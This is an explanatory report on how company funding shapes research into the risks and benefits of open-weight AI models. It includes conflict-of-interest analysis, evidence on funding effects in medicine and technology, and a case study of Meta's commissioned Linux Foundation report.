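# Company-funded research on the risks and benefits of open-weight AI models

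## Open-weight models, the companies that gain from them and the studies they pay for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training to determine how the model turns an input into an output. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are families of open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

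Several companies that release open-weight models also pay for research on the models' economic value, the danger they add and what governments should do about them. Companies that sell closed models study the same questions but have the opposite interest in the answers. Government officials use this research when they consider limits on release, so readers need to know what each study's funder stood to gain.

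"Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source", although journalists often use the terms interchangeably. A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data private and attaching conditions to the licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a recent example, a model with 816 billion parameters. Its licence has commercial terms that let many developers, though not all, use it for free. The model fits on two top-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who runs it that way needs nothing further from Meta, and Meta cannot see what they ask it to do.

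### Why release is permanent

The developer of a closed model can suspend an account, tighten a filter overnight or take the model offline. These controls don't work on copies of a model that other people hold. Meta put the weights of Muse Spark Open on four download services run by Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft. If all four removed the file, copies already downloaded would still work. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, and can thereby remove refusals that the developer trained in.

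Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies defending open weights, concedes this and also that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the letter's best-known sceptic, likewise says that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

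A regulator can let a closed model onto the market and order corrections later if problems appear. With open weights, a government must decide before it has evidence of harm, because it cannot recall the files if the risk turns out to be large. It can lift a restriction if the risk turns out to be small, but it cannot recover the lost years of use or undo the gains foreign developers made in the meantime. Either choice depends on estimates of the model's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and of its benefit beyond what people would otherwise have used.

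Both sides say they want evidence, but they disagree about where the burden of proof should lie. The letter's signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing before release. Where evidence is missing, a release could go ahead under the first rule but would have to wait for tests under the second. Under either rule, much depends on who does the research. The developer is usually in the best position to do it, because it has the model before anyone else and has the computing power to study it.

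### Who gains from which finding

| Type of company | Examples | How open weights affect its income | Findings that help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasers of open-weight models | Meta, IBM, Mistral, Alibaba, Z.ai | Free models bring users to other products: advertising, cloud computing, consulting, paid access to hosted models | Low marginal risk, large economic benefit |
| Chip sellers | Nvidia, AMD | More people running models means more demand for chips | The same |
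| Hosting platforms | Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks AI | They store or run models that other companies made | The same |
| Investors in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Start-ups can build products without paying to train a model | The same |
| Sellers of closed models | Anthropic | Free substitutes push prices down | High marginal risk, safeguards that users can easily remove |
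| Companies that do both | Google, OpenAI | Depends on which models they keep closed | Low risk from the models they release, high risk from open rivals to the ones they sell |

Nvidia's interest is the easiest to trace because it sells the chips on which most models run, so it gains when models are cheap and plentiful. Shepard (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, noted that open-weight models could widen the use of AI around the world and so raise chip sales. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that Nvidia can afford to offer strong open models at low cost because it earns its money on hardware, and that this would put pressure on Anthropic's prices. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models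 and the developer community around its hardware.

Meta's case is less simple, because its policy has changed twice in a year. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the Llama models gave Meta influence over how other developers built things, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. 吕 adds that Meta had a competitive motive, because a free model makes it harder for rivals to charge a premium for theirs. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as the company's first AI model without open weights. Meta resumed open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It also offers developers access to Muse models through its own API. Meta therefore had a different stake in a study it paid for in 2024, when it was giving away its best models,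 than it would have had in May 2026.

OpenAI and Google also have a stake in both open-weight and closed models, but a larger one in closed models. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, which Fortune (2025) reported was the company's first open language model since GPT-2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes a family of lightweight open models that share technology with Gemini, its closed family. Such a company would probably benefit most from research finding that its own open models are safe but that any rivaling its paid products are not. This is an inference from how the two companies earn money, and it does not mean that either has skewed a study.

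Companies' interests also depend on which country's models a study covers. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the most capable US open-weight model, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained in August of American restrictions that benefit foreign labs. Meta would gain from a finding that open weights are safe in general, and also from a finding that Chinese open weights in particular are risky. The second finding would do much less for a chip seller or a hosting platform that profits from whichever model people choose.

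### The letter of July 2026

By July 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Washington was debating restrictions. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and observed that sellers of closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

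Two days later, 25 companies and groups published their letter. The signers included Meta, IBM and Mistral, which release open-weight models; Nvidia, which sells chips; Hugging Face, which hosts models; and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Microsoft, which 吕 calls OpenAI's largest shareholder, also signed, and 吕 reads this as a hedge against depending on a single closed supplier. The most prominent companies that did not sign were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) identified these three as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown.

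Two of the three, Google and OpenAI, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 28 July the signers included Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identified as Anthropic's largest investor. By 3 August the copy of the letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names, but not Anthropic's. Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are also absent, but Chinese developers were unlikely to sign a letter about American leadership, so their absence is not evidence of their interests.

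A company's signature on the letter defending open weights is weaker evidence of its financial interests than it seems. OpenAI signed about four days after warning policymakers about open weights, and its sources of income had not changed in between. The list of signatories is more useful for checking the people and organisations connected to a study. Meta offered Muse Spark Open through seven API platforms on its first day, and six of them (Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius and Together AI) had signed by 3 August. So had organisations that a reader might assume are neutral: the Linux Foundation, which publishes research on open-source AI, the research group EleutherAI, and Arena, which runs a public ranking of models.

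After Anthropic's refusal, David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban. He granted that banning Chinese open models would shield American AI companies, including his own, from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that broad access helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

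Neither text settles the matter, because the letter contains no data or references and Amodei's virus example is an argument about what could happen. He says himself that testing should answer the question. His commercial position is no reason to think he is wrong about viruses, nor do Nvidia's chip sales refute its case for cheaper AI.

### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* used nearly the same words, but referred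 to circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. Under the 2009 wording, an OpenAI employee who measures the dangers of an OpenAI model has a conflict of interest from the start of the project, whether or not it affects the results.

Bias, unlike a conflict of interest, is a systematic error that pushes results in one direction. It can arise without any money, for instance in a researcher who has believed in open-source software for thirty years. Research misconduct is narrower, and under US federal rules it means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Pointing out a conflict of interest does not accuse anyone of bias or misconduct, but it is a reason to examine the research more closely.

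The Institute of Medicine judges the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm would be. Influence is more likely when the researcher has more discretion. An economist who must guess what thousands of firms would have paid if open models had not existed has far more room to steer the result than an engineer who runs a fixed public test on an employer's model.

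### Four kinds of study

Economic studies estimate what open models save their users or add to output, wages or jobs. The best-known example is a Linux Foundation report that Meta sponsored. The results of these studies depend on what the researchers assume users would have chosen instead, since a free model saves a company nothing if it would otherwise have used a different free model. The studies seldom quantify harm, so they can't show whether the risk is acceptable, even when the benefit is very large.

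Marginal-risk studies compare what people can do with a model to what they could do without it. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study of its own gpt-oss. The researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before anyone else did, by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges. They then compared the result with other open and closed models. OpenAI itself chose the attack, the comparison and the release date.

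A safety test only records how one model behaves under set conditions, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or how far it gets with a dangerous task. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had strong safeguards across the risks it measured and met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. The company published detailed results in a model card on the day of release and promised the full evaluation report for later, after the weights were out. Safety tests don't measure marginal risk, though people easily confuse the two. A model can fail a refusal test and add almost no risk because older models give the same answers. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals from a model that passed and make it dangerous.

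Think tanks, trade associations and companies all write policy analyses, which use evidence to argue for a rule and may contain no new measurements. The step from "the evidence shows little added risk" to "governments should not restrict release" is the weak point to look for, because it also requires a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof.

### The order of checks

Readers can use the funder's interest to identify which choices in a study deserve suspicion, but they then need to examine the study's methods to judge whether those choices were wrong.

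1. Find out who paid. The money may have passed through a think tank or a foundation, and support can also come in kind, as computing power, data or access to a model.
2. Work out which finding would have helped the payer at the time of the study. A result that goes against the payer's interest deserves some extra credit.
3. Read what the authors disclosed, and look for any right of the sponsor to approve, delay or stop publication.
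4. Decide which of the four kinds of study it is, and find the baseline, meaning the existing tools or situation against which the authors measured added risk or benefit. Then ask how the result would change under a different baseline that is just as reasonable.
5. Look for work on the same question by people with other interests, such as a rival company or a government testing body.
6. Compare the conclusion, and above all the press release, with what the researchers measured.

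## Does company funding change what studies find?

Company funding does change what studies find in medicine, on average. Drug companies have paid for clinical trials for decades, most trial reports name the funder, and many trials compare the same treatments in similar ways. Researchers can therefore group trials by funder and check for a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than unsponsored ones do. Hardly anyone has made such a comparison for AI research, and nobody appears to have made one for research on open-weight models.

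### Drug trials

The main summary of the medical evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. They gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

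Lundh and colleagues compared sponsored studies with others using a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the same share among other studies. The ratio was 1.27 for results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 for the studies' overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). If 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

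The sponsored trials did as well as the others on most standard quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Someone using a quality checklist would therefore have missed the bias. But the sponsored papers' conclusions matched their own results less often than the other papers' did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

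These ratios don't prove that money changed any result, since companies might simply fund better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective in trials involving its manufacturer or marketer than in trials against the same rivals without that involvement.

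Most of this gap arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, a public record of a trial's plan made before the trial starts. Other transparency rules changed in the same years, so pre-registration may not explain the whole drop.

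The closest medical parallel to a study of what open models are worth is a cost-effectiveness study, which depends on assumptions about prices and alternatives as well as on measurements. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed such studies of statins, a family of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the company's statin was good value, whether it was compared with a placebo or a competing statin.

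Some medical comparisons find no funding effect. In surgery, five of eleven studies found an effect and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Only two of the eleven searched for trials systematically, and neither found an effect.

Partial funding and personal ties also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and about 80% of those they funded jointly with others. In a study described in Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials*, Ahn, Keyhani and colleagues found that lead investigators' financial ties to drug companies were associated with positive results, even after they accounted for who funded the trial.

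### Technology research

Studies of technology research have mostly counted ties to companies or sorted papers by topic, and few have compared findings. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) studied computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose research funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted jobs, internships and funding during graduate study, they found ties for 125 of 148 (84%).

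Abdalla and Abdalla found that 84% of computer science professors at four elite universities had industry ties at some point in their careers. That share leaves out 119 professors with too little public information, and if none of them had ties, it would fall to 47%. People often misquote the 84% figure. For example, Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) gave it as the share of all computer science professors who receive industry funding. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from the rest.

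*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies and universities choose to study. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. They then searched the papers by keyword for risks that arise once people use a system, such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medical settings. About 4% of the company papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6% of the university papers. The gap was widest for misinformation, with 8 company papers and 53 university papers after the researchers divided credit among co-authors.

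Safety or reliability was the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies had not avoided safety in general. The share of papers on hallucinations and other factual or coding errors was about twice as large for the companies as for the universities. Customers complain about errors, so a company can profit from studying them, while a paper on how its model spreads misinformation mostly creates trouble for it. This explanation fits the keyword counts, but they cannot confirm it, and they do not show whether company papers reached more favorable conclusions.

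Social media research shows a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 295 papers in leading journals had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Most of those papers did not disclose the ties. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The researchers did not test whether the ties biased the findings and left that to future work.

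Research on AI coding assistants comes closer to testing whether funding changes findings, because both sellers and outsiders have measured how the tools affect programmers' speed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) compares their results. GitHub, which sells the assistant Copilot, found that programmers finished a task about 56% faster with it, and Google measured a 21% gain in a company setting. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that 16 experienced developers were 19% slower with the tools of early 2025.

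The GitHub and METR trials differed in setting as well as funding. GitHub ran a controlled experiment, while METR's developers worked on mature open-source code. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies and found a large gain in laboratory experiments (0.73 standard deviations), a small and uncertain one in companies (0.19) and practically none in open-source projects (0.01). The setting alone could therefore account for much of the difference between the two trials' results. Maier and colleagues tested six features of the studies as explanations, but not the source of funding.

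### What this implies for open-weight research

A comparison like Cochrane's would need dozens of studies on the same question with known funders, and these do not yet exist for open-weight models. Anyone who discounts a study of open models because a company funded it is therefore extrapolating from other fields, mainly medicine.

Company funding could influence findings on open-weight models more than it does in medicine. Drug trials have standard outcomes, regulators who inspect the data and journals that require pre-registration. An economist estimating the value of open models has none of these constraints, which is why the statin studies are a worrying precedent.

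There is also reason to expect a smaller effect in safety tests of open-weight models, because a company has more to lose by shading a result when it expects others to repeat the test. If Meta publishes its method for testing an open-weight model, a sceptic with enough computing power can download the same model and repeat the test. Repeating a drug trial is harder because it requires patients and a lot of money. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average.

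### How money can tilt research without fraud

A sponsor can influence research before it starts by deciding which questions get money. The tobacco industry's research council paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler method called industrial selection. A company finds researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, then funds them without interfering in their work. No researcher has to change a view or hide a result. If Meta funded ten honest studies of what start-ups save with open models and none of what fraudsters gain from them, the studies together would give a misleading picture of the models' risks and benefits, even if each one was accurate.

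The choice of baseline can also change what a study finds. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker drugs. A company that releases open weights gains from a weak baseline in an economic study, which can make its model look far better than the alternatives. In a risk study it gains from a strong baseline, which can make the model look no more dangerous than what already exists. A seller of closed models gains from the reverse. Economic and risk studies address different questions, so different baselines can be legitimate, but researchers should be able to justify each choice without mentioning the result.

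The choice of statistical threshold can also affect what a study finds. When Meta's researchers measured benefits to well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. Meta's joint studies with academics on Facebook's possible effects on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that corrected for testing many outcomes. One of them found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 that rose to 0.076 after correction, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have passed the 0.1 threshold used for well-being. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, but a company that applies stricter standards only to possible harms will report fewer of them.

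A company can also publish studies with favorable results and withhold the rest. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts, but Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. Journals that publish technology research seldom require pre-registration, so outsiders can't count the missing studies. University researchers' results can also go unpublished when a contract gives the sponsor control over publication.

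The mismatch in the sponsored papers Cochrane reviewed suggests that funding may also affect how researchers word their conclusions. Suppose researchers find no added risk on five tests. Their abstract might say the model poses "no meaningful added risk", and the company's press release might call it safe. Nobody has falsified anything, but a reader can see the claim broaden by comparing the test results, the abstract and the press release.

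Finally, companies can afford research that others cannot, and the papers they fund are more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding. Of these, 12% passed a high citation threshold, compared with 4% of papers with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no acknowledged funding. Companies may be good at picking strong projects, but an official who reads only the best-known papers will still see a larger share of company-funded work than exists in the field as a whole.

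### The charge of "grantwashing"

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI safety and well-being, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's largest. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, accused the company of buying the appearance of concern. They argue that researchers with so little money, and without the company's records of how people use ChatGPT, will produce inconclusive studies, which the company can cite as a sign that the science is unsettled.

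The grant sizes are documented, and a study of suicide risk that needs clinical patients and long follow-up is very unlikely to succeed on $50,000. But Matias and Epps overstate the case when they write that such studies "inevitably" fail to reach a conclusion, and they give no figures on how earlier small grants turned out. They also have an interest of their own, as university scientists who want companies to spend 3–5% of their research budgets on independent safety research. For open-weight models, the funding a study needs depends on its question. A few thousand dollars may be enough to check whether a small model still refuses dangerous requests after fine-tuning, but not to find out whether the model improves novices' laboratory work.

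An inconclusive study is easy to mistake for a reassuring one. For example, Cochrane reviewers described sponsored and unsponsored studies as having similar results on harms, but the risk ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, based on four papers. There could be no difference, or sponsored studies could report favourable harms results anywhere from about a third less often to nearly three times as often. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low in quality. A small study of an open model that finds "no significant added risk" needs the same scrutiny of how large a risk it could have missed.

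An inconclusive study helps the company releasing an open-weight model if others must show that the model is harmful. If the company must show that it is safe before release, the same study helps sellers of closed models.

### Is it fair to judge a study by its funder?

Company funding does not make a claim false, as the dispute over a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, illustrates. The article called for research on marginal risk and for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed company ties, including a Meta vice-president and a co-founder of Together AI, which hosts open models. Those ties are a good reason to ask whether the article set the standard of evidence too high,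 but they do not make research on marginal risk a bad idea. Casper and his co-authors found the article's research goals easy to agree with, though too vague.

Readers can judge an argument from the text alone, but with an empirical study they have to trust the researchers about what the paper leaves out, such as tests that the researchers tried and dropped. The funder's stake in the results is useful evidence about those unreported choices, and it becomes less useful as the researchers publish more of their data and methods.

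Defenders of company research also say that companies have data and expertise that others lack. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the industry's harsher critics, accept this and oppose completely separating universities from companies. In medicine, industry funds an estimated 70% of trials, so a doctor who ignored them would miss much of the evidence about drugs. This argument is strongest for research done before release, when only the developer has the model, as when OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. It is weaker after release, when anyone can download the weights.

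A third reply is that every funder has interests. Google once questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of the company, because Google's competitor Oracle had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla observed that Google had accepted their own argument about industry money. Other interests include a foundation's causes and an academic's career. Strauss and colleagues, who criticise corporate research, received money from the Omidyar Network and two other foundations. But interests differ in size and direction. A company might lose billions in sales because of an unfavourable study, while a foundation that dislikes large technology companies will not.

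Comparing studies can be more informative when their funders have opposed interests. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when she compared drug companies only with one another, as one would expect if each favours its own product. If a study funded by Nvidia and one funded by Anthropic agreed about the risk of an open model, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two studies funded by Nvidia.

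### How much to discount a sponsored finding

Readers can use probability to discount a study without dismissing it. Suppose a report finds "no added risk" from an open-weight model, and a reader had previously thought the model was as likely to add risk as not. The rates below are invented.

Suppose that independent researchers report "no added risk" 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Sponsored researchers report it 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. In 200 cases, half of them with added risk and half without, the reports would come out like this:

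| Who did the study | "No added risk" when true (100 cases) | "No added risk" when false (100 cases) | Share of these reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers | 90 | 20 | 90 of 110, or 82% |
| Sponsored researchers | 95 | 60 | 95 of 155, or 61% |

The independent report should raise the reader's belief from 50% to about 82%, and the sponsored one to about 61%. The sponsored report is weak evidence because its authors would often have written the same thing about a dangerous model. Even three sponsored reports would raise the reader's belief only to about 80%, if their errors were unrelated. They would add much less if all three teams had used the same flawed baseline.

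But with these rates, a reader could trust this sponsor's findings of added risk, which go against its interest, as much as those of independent researchers. Sponsored researchers report added risk in 40 of the 100 cases where it exists and in 5 of the 100 where it does not, so 40 of their 45 reports are right, or 89%. Independent researchers are right in 80 of their 90 reports of added risk, which is also 89%.

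The gap in the invented example is slightly wider than the one in medicine. Sponsored researchers report "no added risk" 1.41 times as often as independent ones, while Cochrane's ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34. If sponsored researchers wrongly reported "no added risk" about 52% of the time instead of 60%, the example would match the medical ratio, and the reader's belief would rise to 64% instead of 61%.

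A reader can learn about the rate of false reassurance by examining the study. If the baseline is fair, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and outsiders have repeated the main test, then a rate of 60% is too pessimistic. At 20%, the sponsored report would raise the reader's belief to 83%, about as far as the independent one would.

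## Tracing who paid for a think-tank or commissioned report

A reader can't discount a sponsored study without knowing who sponsored it. The sponsor is harder to identify for think-tank papers and commissioned reports than for journal articles, because no journal editor requires authors to declare their ties. Much of the evidence is public but scattered across report covers, membership lists, CVs and advertisements.

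### Where to look

It saves time to start with what the publisher volunteers and then move on to what takes some digging.

1. The title page, acknowledgements and back page. Look for phrases such as "commissioned by" or "in partnership with". A text search for a company's name can miss its logo, so look at the pages themselves.
2. The publisher's donors or members. Check the board as well, because a large member may have a seat on it.
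3. The authors and any experts they quote. CVs and staff pages show grants, second jobs and advisory posts. Shareholdings are harder to find. Note when each tie began.
4. In-kind support. Besides computing power, data or model access, this can include introductions to people to interview.
5. The promotion. Find out who announced the study, who paid to advertise it and who spoke at the launch. A company sometimes describes its role more plainly than the publisher does.

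### How much control each tie gives

Control here means choosing the research question and deciding who does the work, who sees the draft and whether the study is published. The order below is a judgement about typical arrangements, and the terms of a contract can change it. For example, a project grant that lets the funder approve the text gives the funder as much control as a commission does.

| Tie | What the company can usually decide |
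|---|---|
| It employs an author | Whether the study happens, who works on it and whether it comes out |
| It commissions the study | The question, the budget and the deadline, and sometimes changes to the draft |
| It gives a grant for the project | Which proposal gets the money |
| It is a member with a board seat | The publisher's strategy, together with the other board members |
| It donates to the publisher's general work | Whether to donate again |
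| It is an ordinary member | Very little |
| An author owns its shares | Nothing |

Shares come last because they give the company no say in the report, but they can still bias an author. An economist with stock in an AI start-up gains if the start-up does well, while a consultant on a fixed fee gets the same amount whatever the result. The size of a financial tie matters too. A donor that provides a third of a think tank's budget probably has more influence than a company that commissions one small survey.

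### What Meta bought from the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that supports open-source projects such as Linux and PyTorch, and companies pay to be members. On 21 May 2025 its research arm published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, which reviewed existing evidence and found that open models save businesses money. Meta commissioned the study, and the Foundation disclosed this on the cover.

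The Linux Foundation's *LF Research Sponsorship Prospectus*, from October 2024, lists questions for anyone commissioning a study, including which hypothesis the customer wants to test, "or headlines desired from research". It describes the finished work as "high-value marketing collateral". For most survey sizes, the price works out at $675 per question and $675 per "insight", plus charges for respondents and charts.

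A company that put $15,000 into one of the Foundation's own studies could suggest questions and review the report before publication. Companies without the money could instead circulate a survey or introduce experts to serve as interviewees or peer reviewers, so even a supporter that paid nothing could help choose who checked the work.

The question about headlines doesn't prove that Meta ordered any, and a hypothesis can fail when tested. But researchers who ask a customer which headlines it wants will know the answer when they choose which evidence to include. That matters a good deal in a literature review, where choosing evidence is most of the work.

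The Linux Foundation's *LF Research 2027 Prospectus* repeats the question and lists Meta's study as an example of funded research. Commissioned work now costs between $25,000 and $200,000. Neither edition gives the price Meta paid or the terms of its contract, so it is unclear whether Meta could ask for changes. Both editions offer digital badges to contributors, including ghostwriters, so a report's cover may not name everyone who wrote it.

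On its web page for potential sponsors, *Why Work With LF Research?*, the Linux Foundation offers studies that communicate "how the open approach drives innovation". A researcher with that aim has already assumed that the open approach does drive innovation. However, the Foundation publishes many of its datasets under an open licence, so outsiders can reanalyse its surveys.

Meta also joined the Foundation at the highest membership level, Platinum, in August 2020, when it was still called Facebook. Its head of open source, Kathy Kam, took a seat on the board (Linux Foundation, 2020). In February 2026, Meta was still listed as a Platinum member, along with Google, Microsoft, IBM and nine others, out of nearly 2,000 members (Linux Foundation, 2026).

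Linux Foundation staff who published an unfavourable study of open models would annoy several of their largest members at once, although Meta's one board seat among many does not let it dictate a report. Readers can also look at the Foundation's research advisory board to learn how it picks its topics. *The Linux Foundation Launches Research Division to Explore Open Source Ecosystems* (insideHPC, 2021) describes the board as a rotating committee of community leaders and experts set up to influence the research agenda.

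### The Harvard professor

The study quotes Frank Nagle, who researches the economics of open-source software, as a Harvard professor. He is also the Foundation's advising chief economist, so a reader who saw both titles might suspect the Foundation of passing off its own economist as an outsider.

The dates don't support that charge. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced his appointment on 20 May, one day before the study came out, so he had almost certainly given the quote by then. He was still an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, and the title was correct. The announcement gives no start date, and he and the Foundation had presumably been discussing the job for some time. The Foundation could have added a line about the new job, but the omission isn't evidence of concealment.

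Nagle has an older and better documented tie to the Foundation. His CV lists four grants from it, shared with Karim Lakhani: $500,000 in 2018, $509,000 in 2020, $500,000 in 2022 and $150,000 in 2024, about $1.66 million in total (Nagle 2025). He also co-directed a joint initiative of Harvard Business School and the Foundation from 2018. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gave him two grants of $150,000.

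Research grants usually pay for staff and data, and the reports Nagle wrote for the Foundation in those years were about open-source software and its security, not AI. Still, his relationship with the Foundation was seven years old when the study appeared, and someone who checked only his job title would have missed it. He was also commenting on a review that relied partly on his own research, including an estimate of what companies would spend on software if open source did not exist.

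His CV also shows that one researcher can have ties to organisations with different interests. From 2022 to 2024 Nagle was a senior fellow at the Omidyar Network, which helped fund the study by Strauss and colleagues that criticised corporate AI research.

Nagle said in the announcement that in his new job he would work to expand open source's market position, particularly in AI, through "partnerships, research and advocacy". Public accounts did not always mention the job. Dragone's *From the Hilltop to Capitol Hill* gave both of Nagle's titles in an account of a June event in a congressional office building. A week later, Tech Newsday's *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings* (2025) called him only "Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School".

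According to the announcement, Nagle advises start-ups in data and analytics. Start-ups sometimes pay advisers in shares, but the Foundation did not say whether he held any.

### How Meta's name dropped out

When Meta advertised the study in *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth*, it said that it had commissioned the work and presented the results as evidence for models "like Llama", which Meta makes. Meta's *New research*, a paid post on the news site Axios, was labelled "A message from: Meta" and also disclosed the commission. It ended by connecting the findings to Meta's campaign to make openness the industry standard.

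The Foundation was less consistent. On the day of publication it held a roundtable with Meta in Washington, at the National Press Club, according to ELLAK's *Roundtable* (2025). The Linux Foundation's invitation, *Roundtable* (2025), said the two had "collaborated" on the research, so someone who read only the invitation would not have known that one host had paid the other. A photograph in the Foundation's June newsletter shows Nagle with study author Anna Hermansen and Meta's head of economic opportunity and advocacy.

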